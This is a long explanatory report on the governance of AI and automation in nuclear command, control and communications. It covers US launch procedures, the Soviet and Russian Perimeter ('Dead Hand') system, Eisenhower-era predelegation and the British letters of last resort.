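# Who sets the rules for automated nuclear retaliation: the governance of AI in nuclear command, control and communications

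## How nuclear command works and where AI enters it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each has some form of NC3, and most publish very little about it. Some have arranged for retaliation to go ahead even if their leaders are dead. Retaliation is automated when a machine determines whether some of the conditions for it are met, or sends the order itself. The question of who should set the rules for such machines dates from the Cold War, and AI has revived it.

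The American system is by far the best documented. It grew piece by piece from the 1950s and, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, landlines and the receiving terminals aboard submarines and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising it to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes its replacement as a key opportunity to introduce AI.

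The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook, lists five functions:

- Situation monitoring, or situational awareness: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, intelligence and commanders in the field.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using them.
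- Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch, to stop or to disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

"AI in NC3" can refer to a program that predicts when a radar will need repair, which is part of force management, or to one that ranks targets, which is part of planning. The stakes are very different in the two cases. The term's meaning also varies by country. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China it refers mainly to the software of command systems.

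### From warning to launch

A land-based missile fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, the Congressional Research Service estimates in its briefing on launch authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs what would happen in those minutes, based partly on interviews with a former head of the nuclear forces.

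Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket engines almost immediately after launch. Ground stations pass the data to the joint American and Canadian warning command (NORAD) in Colorado; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces and their operations.

Assessment takes longer. Warning teams compare the signal with intelligence and give their commanders an initial confidence level. For the highest confidence, they want two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, because an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But ground radars would not detect the missile until about ten minutes after launch, a third of the way through its flight. NORAD's commander judges whether the sensor data are credible and whether North America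 is under attack.

Meanwhile, a telephone conference has begun to bring in more senior officials. In an ambiguous case, the officers on duty would bring in the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately, perhaps before the radars had confirmed anything. The president alone holds launch authority, the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and the advisers can argue but cannot veto the decision.

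A military aide stays close to the president at all times, carrying a briefcase called the "football". It holds a short menu of attack plans that STRATCOM keeps up to date. The president can pick one, ask for a new one or wait. Analysts commonly put the time for all this at under ten minutes, in which planners could build a small strike but not a large one.

The president then proves their identity by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". This code does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Transmission could take one minute. Crews receive the message within seconds and check it against codes from a locked safe.

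At the missile fields, the two officers in each crew must turn their keys together to carry out a launch order. This is a positive human action, a deliberate step by a person without which the order cannot proceed. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of any two crews are enough to launch them, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. The arrangement guards well against a lone officer who wants to start a war but poorly against a valid order based on a mistake, because the crews can check where the order came from but not the reasons for it. Silo-based missiles can launch about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine-based missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

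This haste arises because missiles in silos sit at known locations, where an attacker could destroy them before they are launched. Launch under attack, often called launch on warning, means firing after warning of an attack but before the attacking warheads land, though Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reserves "launch under attack" for waiting until the first detonations. The alternative is to retaliate after the attack with the weapons that survive. The ability to do this is called a second-strike capability, and it usually depends on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Submarines are slower to launch their missiles, but this matters little when a state plans to retaliate after an attack.

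Analysts disagree about how strongly the American system pushes a president to fire early. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, hold that the policy drives the president "invariably" to launch under attack. Defenders of the prompt launch option, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that the president is free to wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Both sides agree that a president could wait, but not on whether one would with hundreds of missiles at stake and eight or nine minutes to think, a choice no president has yet faced in a real nuclear attack.

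### Always and never

American officers sum up the demands on NC3 as "always/never". The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, in any conditions, and must never fire otherwise. Engineers call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

Preventing unauthorized use and keeping weapons usable conflict in nearly every design choice. An electronic lock on a warhead makes theft and mutiny less dangerous, but it also means that a code has to reach the crew during a nuclear war. Letting any two of five crews launch a squadron's missiles keeps the force usable if the other three are dead, but it also makes one officer's refusal less likely to stop a launch.

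The conflict is sharpest when one person holds all launch authority, because an enemy who kills that person in time, or cuts the communication links, might escape retaliation. Strategists call such an attack a decapitation strike. Concentrated command systems are the most exposed. Saltini and colleagues note that India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises worries about a single point of failure.

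The mildest remedy is to protect the communications link between leaders and nuclear forces. The United States keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles by remote control. In 1961 the Air Force developed a rocket to broadcast launch codes from the sky if other communications failed. These systems still require someone with authority to be alive to give the order.

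Predelegation deals with that by giving subordinates launch authority in advance, for use under stated conditions. According to Hays, classified procedures empower a general or admiral aboard an American command aircraft to direct nuclear operations if the ground centers are gone. How those procedures fit with the president's sole authority is not public.

Pre-committed retaliation goes further than this. It is a nuclear response decided before an attack and carried out if set conditions are met. The conditions can be written into a letter or a law, or built into a circuit. If a machine judges any of the conditions or sends the order, the retaliation is automated. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known case. Each of these steps makes "always" more secure against the loss of the leadership but weakens "never", because the conditions might be met for a reason that the people who set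 them did not foresee, when nobody with authority is left to notice.

### Three places for AI

Discussion of AI in this field focuses on strategic warning, decision support and targeting. In strategic warning, AI could combine readings from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. Decision-support software sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options to a human decision-maker. Adaptive targeting means revising the target list as new intelligence arrives, for instance when a mobile launcher moves.

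Saltini and colleagues describe these as one continuous cycle. A satellite registers a launch, the decision-support software works out where the missile is heading and what it threatens, and the targeting software reorders the response options accordingly. Linking the steps is useful, but it also means that an early mistake is passed on to the later steps. A misread heat signature would reach the president as a coherent picture of an attack, with response options to match.

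A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive), which endangers the "never" half of always/never, or miss a real one (a false negative), which endangers "always". For a given sensor, tuning the software to reduce one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. AI might improve this tradeoff by getting more out of the same data, but a model learns from examples, and Su and colleagues stress that there have been very few nuclear crises. Developers would have to rely on simulations, which include only the situations their designers thought of.

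AI could also change nuclear command without being part of it, because better submarine detection in one country might lead another to automate more of its launch system. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* of systems that could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers. A state that no longer trusted its second-strike forces to survive would have reason to fire sooner, and Su and colleagues expect this fear to push states towards launch on warning and more automation.

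### Fixed rules, advisers and deciders

Public argument about "AI and the bomb" tends to run together three quite different things.

One form of automation is a fixed rule wired into a machine. An engineer specifies, for example, that the machine sends a certain signal if particular sensors show explosions and a particular link has been silent for a set number of minutes. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call such a system deterministic because the same input always gives the same output. Outsiders with access could read the rule and test it. The machine needs no AI in the modern sense, and it will apply the rule even in situations the engineer never imagined.

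Another kind of system is a learned model that advises a person. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training examples, rather than writing its rule themselves, and the reasons for any particular output are then hard to recover. The person receives the output, perhaps as a probability that the objects on the screen are warheads, and decides what to do.

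A learned model that decides may be exactly the same software as one that advises. The difference is that the deciding model's output goes to a launcher or a transmitter with no person needed in between.

A state can automate retaliation without any AI, and it can use AI throughout its warning centers while leaving the launch decision to people. Anyone assessing a system needs to know whether its rule was written by people or learned from data, and what its output triggers.

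A human is in the loop when the action cannot happen unless a person acts, and on the loop when the machine acts unless a person stops it. If that person is dead or unreachable, the case that worries planners most, the first arrangement blocks the action and the second lets it proceed. These are working definitions, and governments have not agreed on any. Su and colleagues found that some states equate "human control" with being in the loop, some with being on the loop, and others with something else. The phrase "in the loop" also leaves open how much the person contributes. A president who sees only a model's summary and has a few minutes to act on it is formally in the loop, but may contribute little judgment because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

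### What is known about present use

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from the start. Hays traces it from the computers that processed American air-defence radar data in the 1950s to the satellites that detected missile plumes by their infrared signature in the 1970s. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile warning still relies on rule-based software that identifies a launch and its path, then passes the result to human operators, who validate it.

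Machine-learning models have appeared in supporting tasks. NORAD's Pathfinder tool merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Other programs predict equipment failures. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. STRATCOM told Congress in March 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human in the loop.

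Observers draw opposite conclusions from this record. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, partly because the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. The laboratory partnerships are weak evidence of integration, since the laboratories look after warheads and do not run the command network. STRATCOM's testimony is stronger evidence and is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view, though it describes a gap still to be bridged before AI enters the nuclear architecture.

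Much of the disagreement is about which systems count as part of NC3. Most of its components also serve conventional forces, and Shanahan himself considers the use of AI in neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems almost certain. Leaders could then unknowingly act on information that AI had shaped. Even less is publicly known about states other than the United States.

### Four questions

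Arrangements as different as a sealed letter, a Soviet relay and a software contract can be compared by asking the same questions about each: who wrote the rule, who can change it and how quickly, what is left to the machine, and who is accountable for the result.

In an ordinary American launch, it is fairly clear who sets the rules, what machines do and who is responsible. The president issues the guidance from which planners derive the attack options, and the next president can replace it. Machines detect, track, sort and carry messages, while people confirm the warning, choose the response and turn the keys. The person who gave the order is responsible for it, at least in principle. All of this is less clear when the order comes from someone who died before the attack was over, or from a device that person left running.

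## The Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, is a reserve system designed to send launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the leadership or cut its communications. The Soviet Union built it in the 1970s and 1980s, and Russia still operates it. It comes closer to automated retaliation than any other known deployed system.

"Dead Hand" and "Perimeter" do not mean quite the same thing. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses "Dead Hand" for a whole approach to command, with protected reserve command posts and permission to fire given in advance. Perimeter is one channel within it, a set of rockets that broadcast the launch order in flight. Many other accounts use the names interchangeably, which causes some of the contradictions between them.

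Most of the evidence about Perimeter comes from Soviet officers and designers who talked after the Cold War, along with a few internal documents. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that official sources have confirmed little more than the system's existence.

### The Russian chain of launch authority

Three people in Russia have a nuclear briefcase, called the Cheget: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command body. Officers of a special communications unit, Service "K", accompany all three at all times, according to Russian Life's *Who Guards Russia's Nuclear Button?* (2025). The Cheget, a portable terminal of the nuclear forces' computer-aided command system, Kazbek, entered service in 1985, around the time Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

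Ryabikhin writes that permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds no reliable information on whose agreement the procedure requires. He is almost certain, however, that the Soviet general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

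The briefcases first sent a preliminary command, which only the top leadership could issue. In peacetime the Soviet launch system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command connected the links that would transmit one. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after confirmation, the leaders could choose not to respond.

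The preliminary command did not commit anyone to firing, so the threshold for sending it was not especially high. The Rocket Forces' command center sent it by mistake at least once, according to Podvig, who cites a book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the mistake.

As another safeguard, the leader could give a launch order only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order the staff to generate that signal by hand.

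The practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating went back to a strategic choice of the late 1960s. A government commission, set up to settle a dispute between missile design bureaus, recommended that the Soviet Union absorb an attack and then retaliate. Soviet radars were on Soviet territory and would have given too little warning to launch before the attack landed, and American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos. Retaliation also required few surviving launchers. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

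But somebody still had to be alive to give the order, and the order had to reach the launchers despite the damage. The reserve command posts addressed the first problem, and Perimeter's rockets addressed the second.

### Design, testing and approval

The Soviet defence ministry ordered work on a command rocket in 1974. The Yuzhnoye design bureau, in Soviet Ukraine, adapted an intercontinental missile, the MR UR-100. A design bureau at the Leningrad Polytechnic Institute developed the radio equipment that the rocket carried in place of a nuclear warhead. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* dates the preliminary design to December 1975 and the first successful launch, with a stand-in for the transmitter, to 26 December 1979. Of the seven test flights, six succeeded and one partly succeeded.

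Perimeter is usually said to have entered service in January 1985. Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry gives 1986 on its website, perhaps because flight tests continued until then.

A reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, is better documented. In September 2026 the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative outlet, published a photograph of a poster about the history of the military unit that runs the site, and Podvig published a translation. Engineers first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection in the late 1970s. They chose the mountain partly because its rock lets radio waves through.

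The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, called for technical proposals in February 1981. Its decision of 25 January 1982 started construction of what the military calls Object 1335. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers also approved the work. Since the Soviet collapse, it has continued under presidential decrees, government resolutions and decisions of the defence minister.

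These records show who approved the bunker. They do not show who approved the conditions under which its crew may launch.

### From activation to launch

Yarynich told *Wired* that Perimeter lies half-dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander takes this step, authorising a central or reserve command post in advance to retaliate, probably at the same time as issuing the preliminary command.

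The equipment then monitors a network of sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on national territory. According to various witnesses, the sensors detect seismic shock, light, radiation and air pressure. If they register a strike, the equipment tests whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If any do, and a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, passes with no further sign of attack, Perimeter shuts down on the premise that surviving officials can order retaliation themselves.

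If the communication links have failed, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground.

Each condition guards against a different mistake. Waiting for explosions protects against false missile reports from satellites or radar. The link test keeps the bunker from acting while the leadership can still decide. An earthquake that coincided with a communications failure in peacetime should have no effect, because nobody would have activated the system. The safeguards are weakest in a crisis when the leaders have already given their permission, a single weapon explodes by accident and the links fail for some other reason.

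If the order is sent, the command rockets broadcast it and the authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Surviving missiles in silos can then launch without their crews doing anything. In later versions, the signal also reaches mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. The last person who can stop a silo launch is in the bunker, whereas American missile crews have to turn their keys before their missiles launch.

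| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Activating the system and giving advance permission | The top leadership |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors |
| Testing the links to the General Staff | Machine |
| Passing authority to the bunker | Machine, under the permission already given |
| Sending the launch order | Duty officers in most accounts, a machine in others |
| Broadcasting the order | Command rockets |
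| Launching missiles from silos | Machine |

The tests that Yarynich listed are fixed if/then rules, though Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that the central component runs on artificial intelligence software.

### Was the last step automatic?

The witnesses disagree about the most important step. BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed several of them in the early 1990s, and the National Security Archive later released the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

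Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, gave the strongest testimony that the system was fully automatic. He said in 1992 that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its missiles in response to light, radioactivity and overpressure, even if every command center had been destroyed. He said it would be activated only in a crisis. Bruce Blair, the American researcher who brought the system to wide attention in 1993, also described an automated response at first, but by 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic".

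Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on strategic arms in the Central Committee apparatus, told the interviewers that Dead Hand was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. He said that a person had to switch the system on, but his account leaves unclear whether a person also had to act at the end of the sequence. Yarynich and Hoffman both say more clearly that people were involved in the last step. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) follows this version and calls the system "semiautonomous".

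Two more witnesses said that the military had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that officials thought automatic triggers too dangerous, and that better early warning and readier missiles had made them unnecessary. Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a leading missile research institute, said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, had turned the design down. According to Surikov, Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the main witness for an automatic system.

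The 2001 chapter describes a rejected design of this kind. The leader would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, starting a clock. Unless an order to stop arrived within a certain time, the command rockets would have launched by themselves. A human on the loop could have cancelled the launch after a false alarm, but the planners worried that the cancellation might fail. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed that configuration. It relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich, though, so its account is only partly independent.

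A Soviet document from 1985 is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. Podvig published it in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department responsible for military industry, wrote the document. He complained of a lack of attention to an "extremely important" proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system that the top command would activate in a crisis. He would have had little reason to complain if such a system had just entered service.

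The report of a rejection is well supported, although Surikov is the only source for Akhromeyev's part in it. It is less certain what the equipment could do. In 2006 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic machine and that Perimeter was "something quite different". Twenty years later he responded to Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped upgrade Object 1335 after 2005 and who wrote that the system could now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Podvig answered that this capability was not entirely new and had existed in the 1980s. Most likely, the Soviet system had an automatic setting that the leadership chose not to use. If so, a human took the last step only because policy required it, and outsiders would have no obvious way of knowing if that policy changed.

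Podvig doubts that the setting makes much difference inside the bunker, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does little more than a wire from the light to the lock would. This is persuasive if the officers do exactly what their procedures require. But in his 2025 paper, Podvig argues that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the overall situation before ordering a launch. Such an officer might notice something that the sensors cannot register, such as a leadership that is alive but cut off.

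He is more worried about automation earlier in the sequence, in assessing the warning data and issuing the preliminary command. Soviet designers went far toward automating these steps. According to Ryabikhin, they planned a visual channel through which an operator could evaluate what the warning satellites detected, but later removed it. The chief designers argued that top specialists had written the algorithm and kept testing it, whereas an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who in 1983 judged a satellite alarm to be false.

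### What Russian officials say about it now

The clearest official statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked the Dead Hand in a social media exchange with Donald Trump. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark was a threat and revealed nothing about the state of the system.

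In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, working with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, reported on a large expansion of Object 1335. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

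Podvig accepts that a major upgrade took place but rejects the word "reactivated", since Russia had never switched the system off. The unit's own chronology supports him on this. Purchases of steel and cable are good evidence of construction, but they cannot show whether anyone changed the launch rules.

The Russian response came mostly from the press and from commentators. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports the upgrade but attributes the finding to the foreign journalists. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026), on the state broadcaster's website, quotes the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov as saying that Perimeter runs around the clock, has never been off and has been modernised. Kazakov is a commentator and does not speak for the military. Even *Strike of Retribution* (Parlamentskaya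 Gazeta, 2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, explains how the system works by repeating what Blair and Yarynich had told American publications.

Kazakov's phrase "around the clock" need not contradict the older accounts of a half-dormant system, since a crew can staff a bunker every day without having permission to launch. It is unknown whether Russia ever gives that permission before it detects an attack, how many explosions the sensors must detect, how long the timer runs, and how free the duty officers are to refuse.

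Perimeter's place in Russian strategy may have changed as well. The 2020 nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other aerospace weapons. If Russia planned to fire on warning, Perimeter would matter only if that plan failed. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the old reasons for waiting still apply.

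### Secrecy and deterrence

A guarantee of retaliation can discourage a decapitation strike only if the attacker knows about it. Belyakov recognized this in 1985, when he described his automatic system and added in brackets, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig compares this with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the leadership has not yet announced it.

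Perimeter stayed secret in much the same way. According to Blair, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in 1984, in what looked like an ordinary test. He later identified it as a rehearsal of the dead-hand system. An American planner who did not understand the test could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, the belief the system needed to dispel.

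Telling the Americans about Perimeter might not have convinced them. Podvig notes that they were very sceptical of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and they would have had trouble verifying a claim about a hidden system. But Moscow did not try to explain even the general principle that its forces would wait for explosions before retaliating and could retaliate without their leaders. Washington interpreted the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as preparation for a first strike.

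Yarynich also credited Perimeter with removing much of the pressure to fire on a radar signal. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. This function worked in secret because only the Soviet leadership had to trust the machine. Yarynich was defending his own work as a designer, but his account fits a strategy built on waiting. Deterrence required people abroad to know about Perimeter, and they now do. The military commentator Mikhail Khodaryonok warned on Russian state television's news service in September 2026 that no enemy could escape retaliation by paralysing the leadership, according to *Expert Khodaryonok Explains the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026).

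### The four questions applied to Perimeter

Soviet engineers and officers wrote the rule, and the leaders of the party, government and General Staff decided what to build. According to Surikov, a single marshal decided whether a machine could send the final order. No parliament or court is known to have taken part in these decisions.

Today the Russian president can probably change the rule by secret decree, which the defence minister and the General Staff would carry out. If Khalin is right about the automatic mode, removing the officers from the last step could take very little time and leave no visible trace, whereas rebuilding a bunker takes years and leaves procurement records.

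Once the leadership has activated the system, machines detect the explosions, test the communication links, transfer launch authority, broadcast the order and launch the missiles from their silos. The duty officers' decision is the only human step between activation and launch, and it depends on information that machines have already selected.

Responsibility for a launch is hardest to assign. The leader who gave permission would probably be dead, since the loss of the leadership is one of the conditions for launch. The surviving officers in the bunker could say that they had applied a rule others wrote to facts they could not check.

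## Retaliation ordered in advance: American delegation, British letters and North Korean law

A state can arrange in advance to retaliate after its leaders are dead, without sensors and relays like Perimeter's. The United States did so in the 1950s with written instructions to a few senior commanders. Britain does it with a handwritten letter aboard each of its missile submarines, and North Korea wrote a commitment to automatic retaliation into law in 2022. None of these arrangements needs AI. The American and British ones leave the decision to people, but outsiders do not know whether North Korea's does.

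### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

American predelegation began with air defence. In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions for using nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking American territory, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). He soon came to support broader instructions for attacks that left no time to consult higher authorities or no way to reach them. A 1956 national security paper, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (reproduced in the online archive The President and the Bomb), already provided that only the president could decide what authority to give in advance.

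In May 1957 Eisenhower issued a general authorization. State Department and Pentagon officials then drafted detailed instructions for carrying it out and sent him a version in August 1958, according to a document list from the National Security Archive. He approved the instructions in late 1959, but the surviving copy carries dates up to 12 May 1960 because he kept having the wording revised. The Joint Chiefs of Staff adapted the instructions for individual commands.

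The authority went to a handful of officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons without presidential approval in response to:

- a missile launched at the United States from a submarine;
- a missile, bomber, air-to-air or strafing attack on a major American force;
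- a major assault by "Sino-Soviet" forces on foreign territory that major American forces occupied;
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. Burr points out that if Warsaw Pact armies had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander would have had the authority to respond with nuclear weapons. The instructions therefore covered first use as well as retaliation.

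Eisenhower worried about loose wording. In a meeting in June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted nobody to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the commanders and check that they all understood the instructions the same way.

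The authority also lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a lawful successor. The February 1957 draft *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb) allowed commanders to strike only necessary military targets, with weapons no larger or more numerous than necessary, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The Atlantic commander had to warn the crews of his manned retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* (Office of the Historian).

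The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives Strategic Air Command two conditions for responding to a nuclear attack on the United States. The attack must "in fact" have occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible. A general had to establish both, whereas Perimeter later used equipment to test for much the same combination. The passage on what the general could do next remains classified.

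### How long delegation lasted

Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected a leak anyway and feared that allied governments would respond by trying to restrict the use of nuclear weapons, or even to expel American forces. The instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s, when a historian mentioned them in print. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) provided documentary proof, and the text of the instructions followed in 2001, with passages removed.

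The declassified papers suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's predelegation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. By the mid-1960s the standing orders had become more rigid. Notes of an October 1968 White House meeting, which the National Security Archive published in 2012, describe orders for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one. Johnson approved a change that allowed a response against only one of the two countries and ended the nuclear response to a conventional attack.

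It is unclear whether or when predelegation ended. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements still existed, and the White House declined to comment. Three years later, the Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to releasing the full instructions because some passages related to current war plans. This may suggest that predelegation continued, but those passages may not have concerned delegation.

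Burr still finds it hard to explain why civilian leaders gave up so much control. Part of his answer is that Eisenhower trusted his commanders and did not believe Soviet leaders would choose to destroy their own country. On those assumptions, Eisenhower would probably never need the instructions, and the risk of having them looked tolerable.

### A rocket to carry the order

Predelegation settled who could give the order, but a Soviet attack would also have hit the transmitters and telephone lines that carried it. The Air Force therefore developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a rocket that carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. Officers would record a short coded message and launch the rocket, and the transmitter would repeat the message from high above the Earth to bomber and missile crews over a wide area.

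The first version, small rockets at three sites in Nebraska, entered service in 1963. In 1967 the Air Force moved the transmitters to Minuteman missiles in Missouri, and it retired the system in 1991. Perimeter's command rockets worked on the same principle, but the American signal went to crews and could not launch missiles directly. No sensor or timer could launch the American rocket, so the system could only transmit a decision that people had already made.

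### The British letters of last resort

One of a new British prime minister's first tasks is to handwrite four identical letters, one to the commander of each of the Royal Navy's Vanguard-class submarines. These submarines carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons, and the navy has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since 1969. Senior officials and officers brief the prime minister on what the weapons can do, but the prime minister chooses the instructions alone and seals the letters. Each letter then goes into a safe inside another safe aboard a submarine.

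Most public knowledge of the letters comes from the historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed former ministers, officials and submariners, notably for the 2008 BBC radio documentary *The Human Button*. By his account, the prime minister has four main options: order the commander to retaliate, order him not to, leave the decision to him, or tell him to place the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia, if that ally still exists. The letter matters only if the prime minister and the deputies he or she has named to decide instead are all dead or out of reach.

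The commander must first judge that the British state has fallen. His checks include listening for naval signals and, according to Hennessy, finding out whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The full list of checks and the length of time he must wait are secret. Prolonged silence is evidence that transmitters have stopped or that the submarine cannot hear them, but it does not identify an attacker, and a commander with orders to retaliate would still need to know whom to strike.

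The crew of a British submarine has the technical means to fire its missiles without a code from London, so the letter supplies only permission. Discipline and the number of people aboard who have to take part prevent an unauthorised launch.

Prime ministers do not disclose what they wrote, and officials destroy the letters unopened when their author leaves office, as they have done with every set so far. The instructions may have changed completely from one prime minister to the next without the public, Parliament or an enemy knowing. The few people who have talked about their intentions did not agree. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said he would have given the order if it had become necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who as defence secretary in the 1960s was among those designated to decide if the prime minister was dead, said he would not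 have retaliated.

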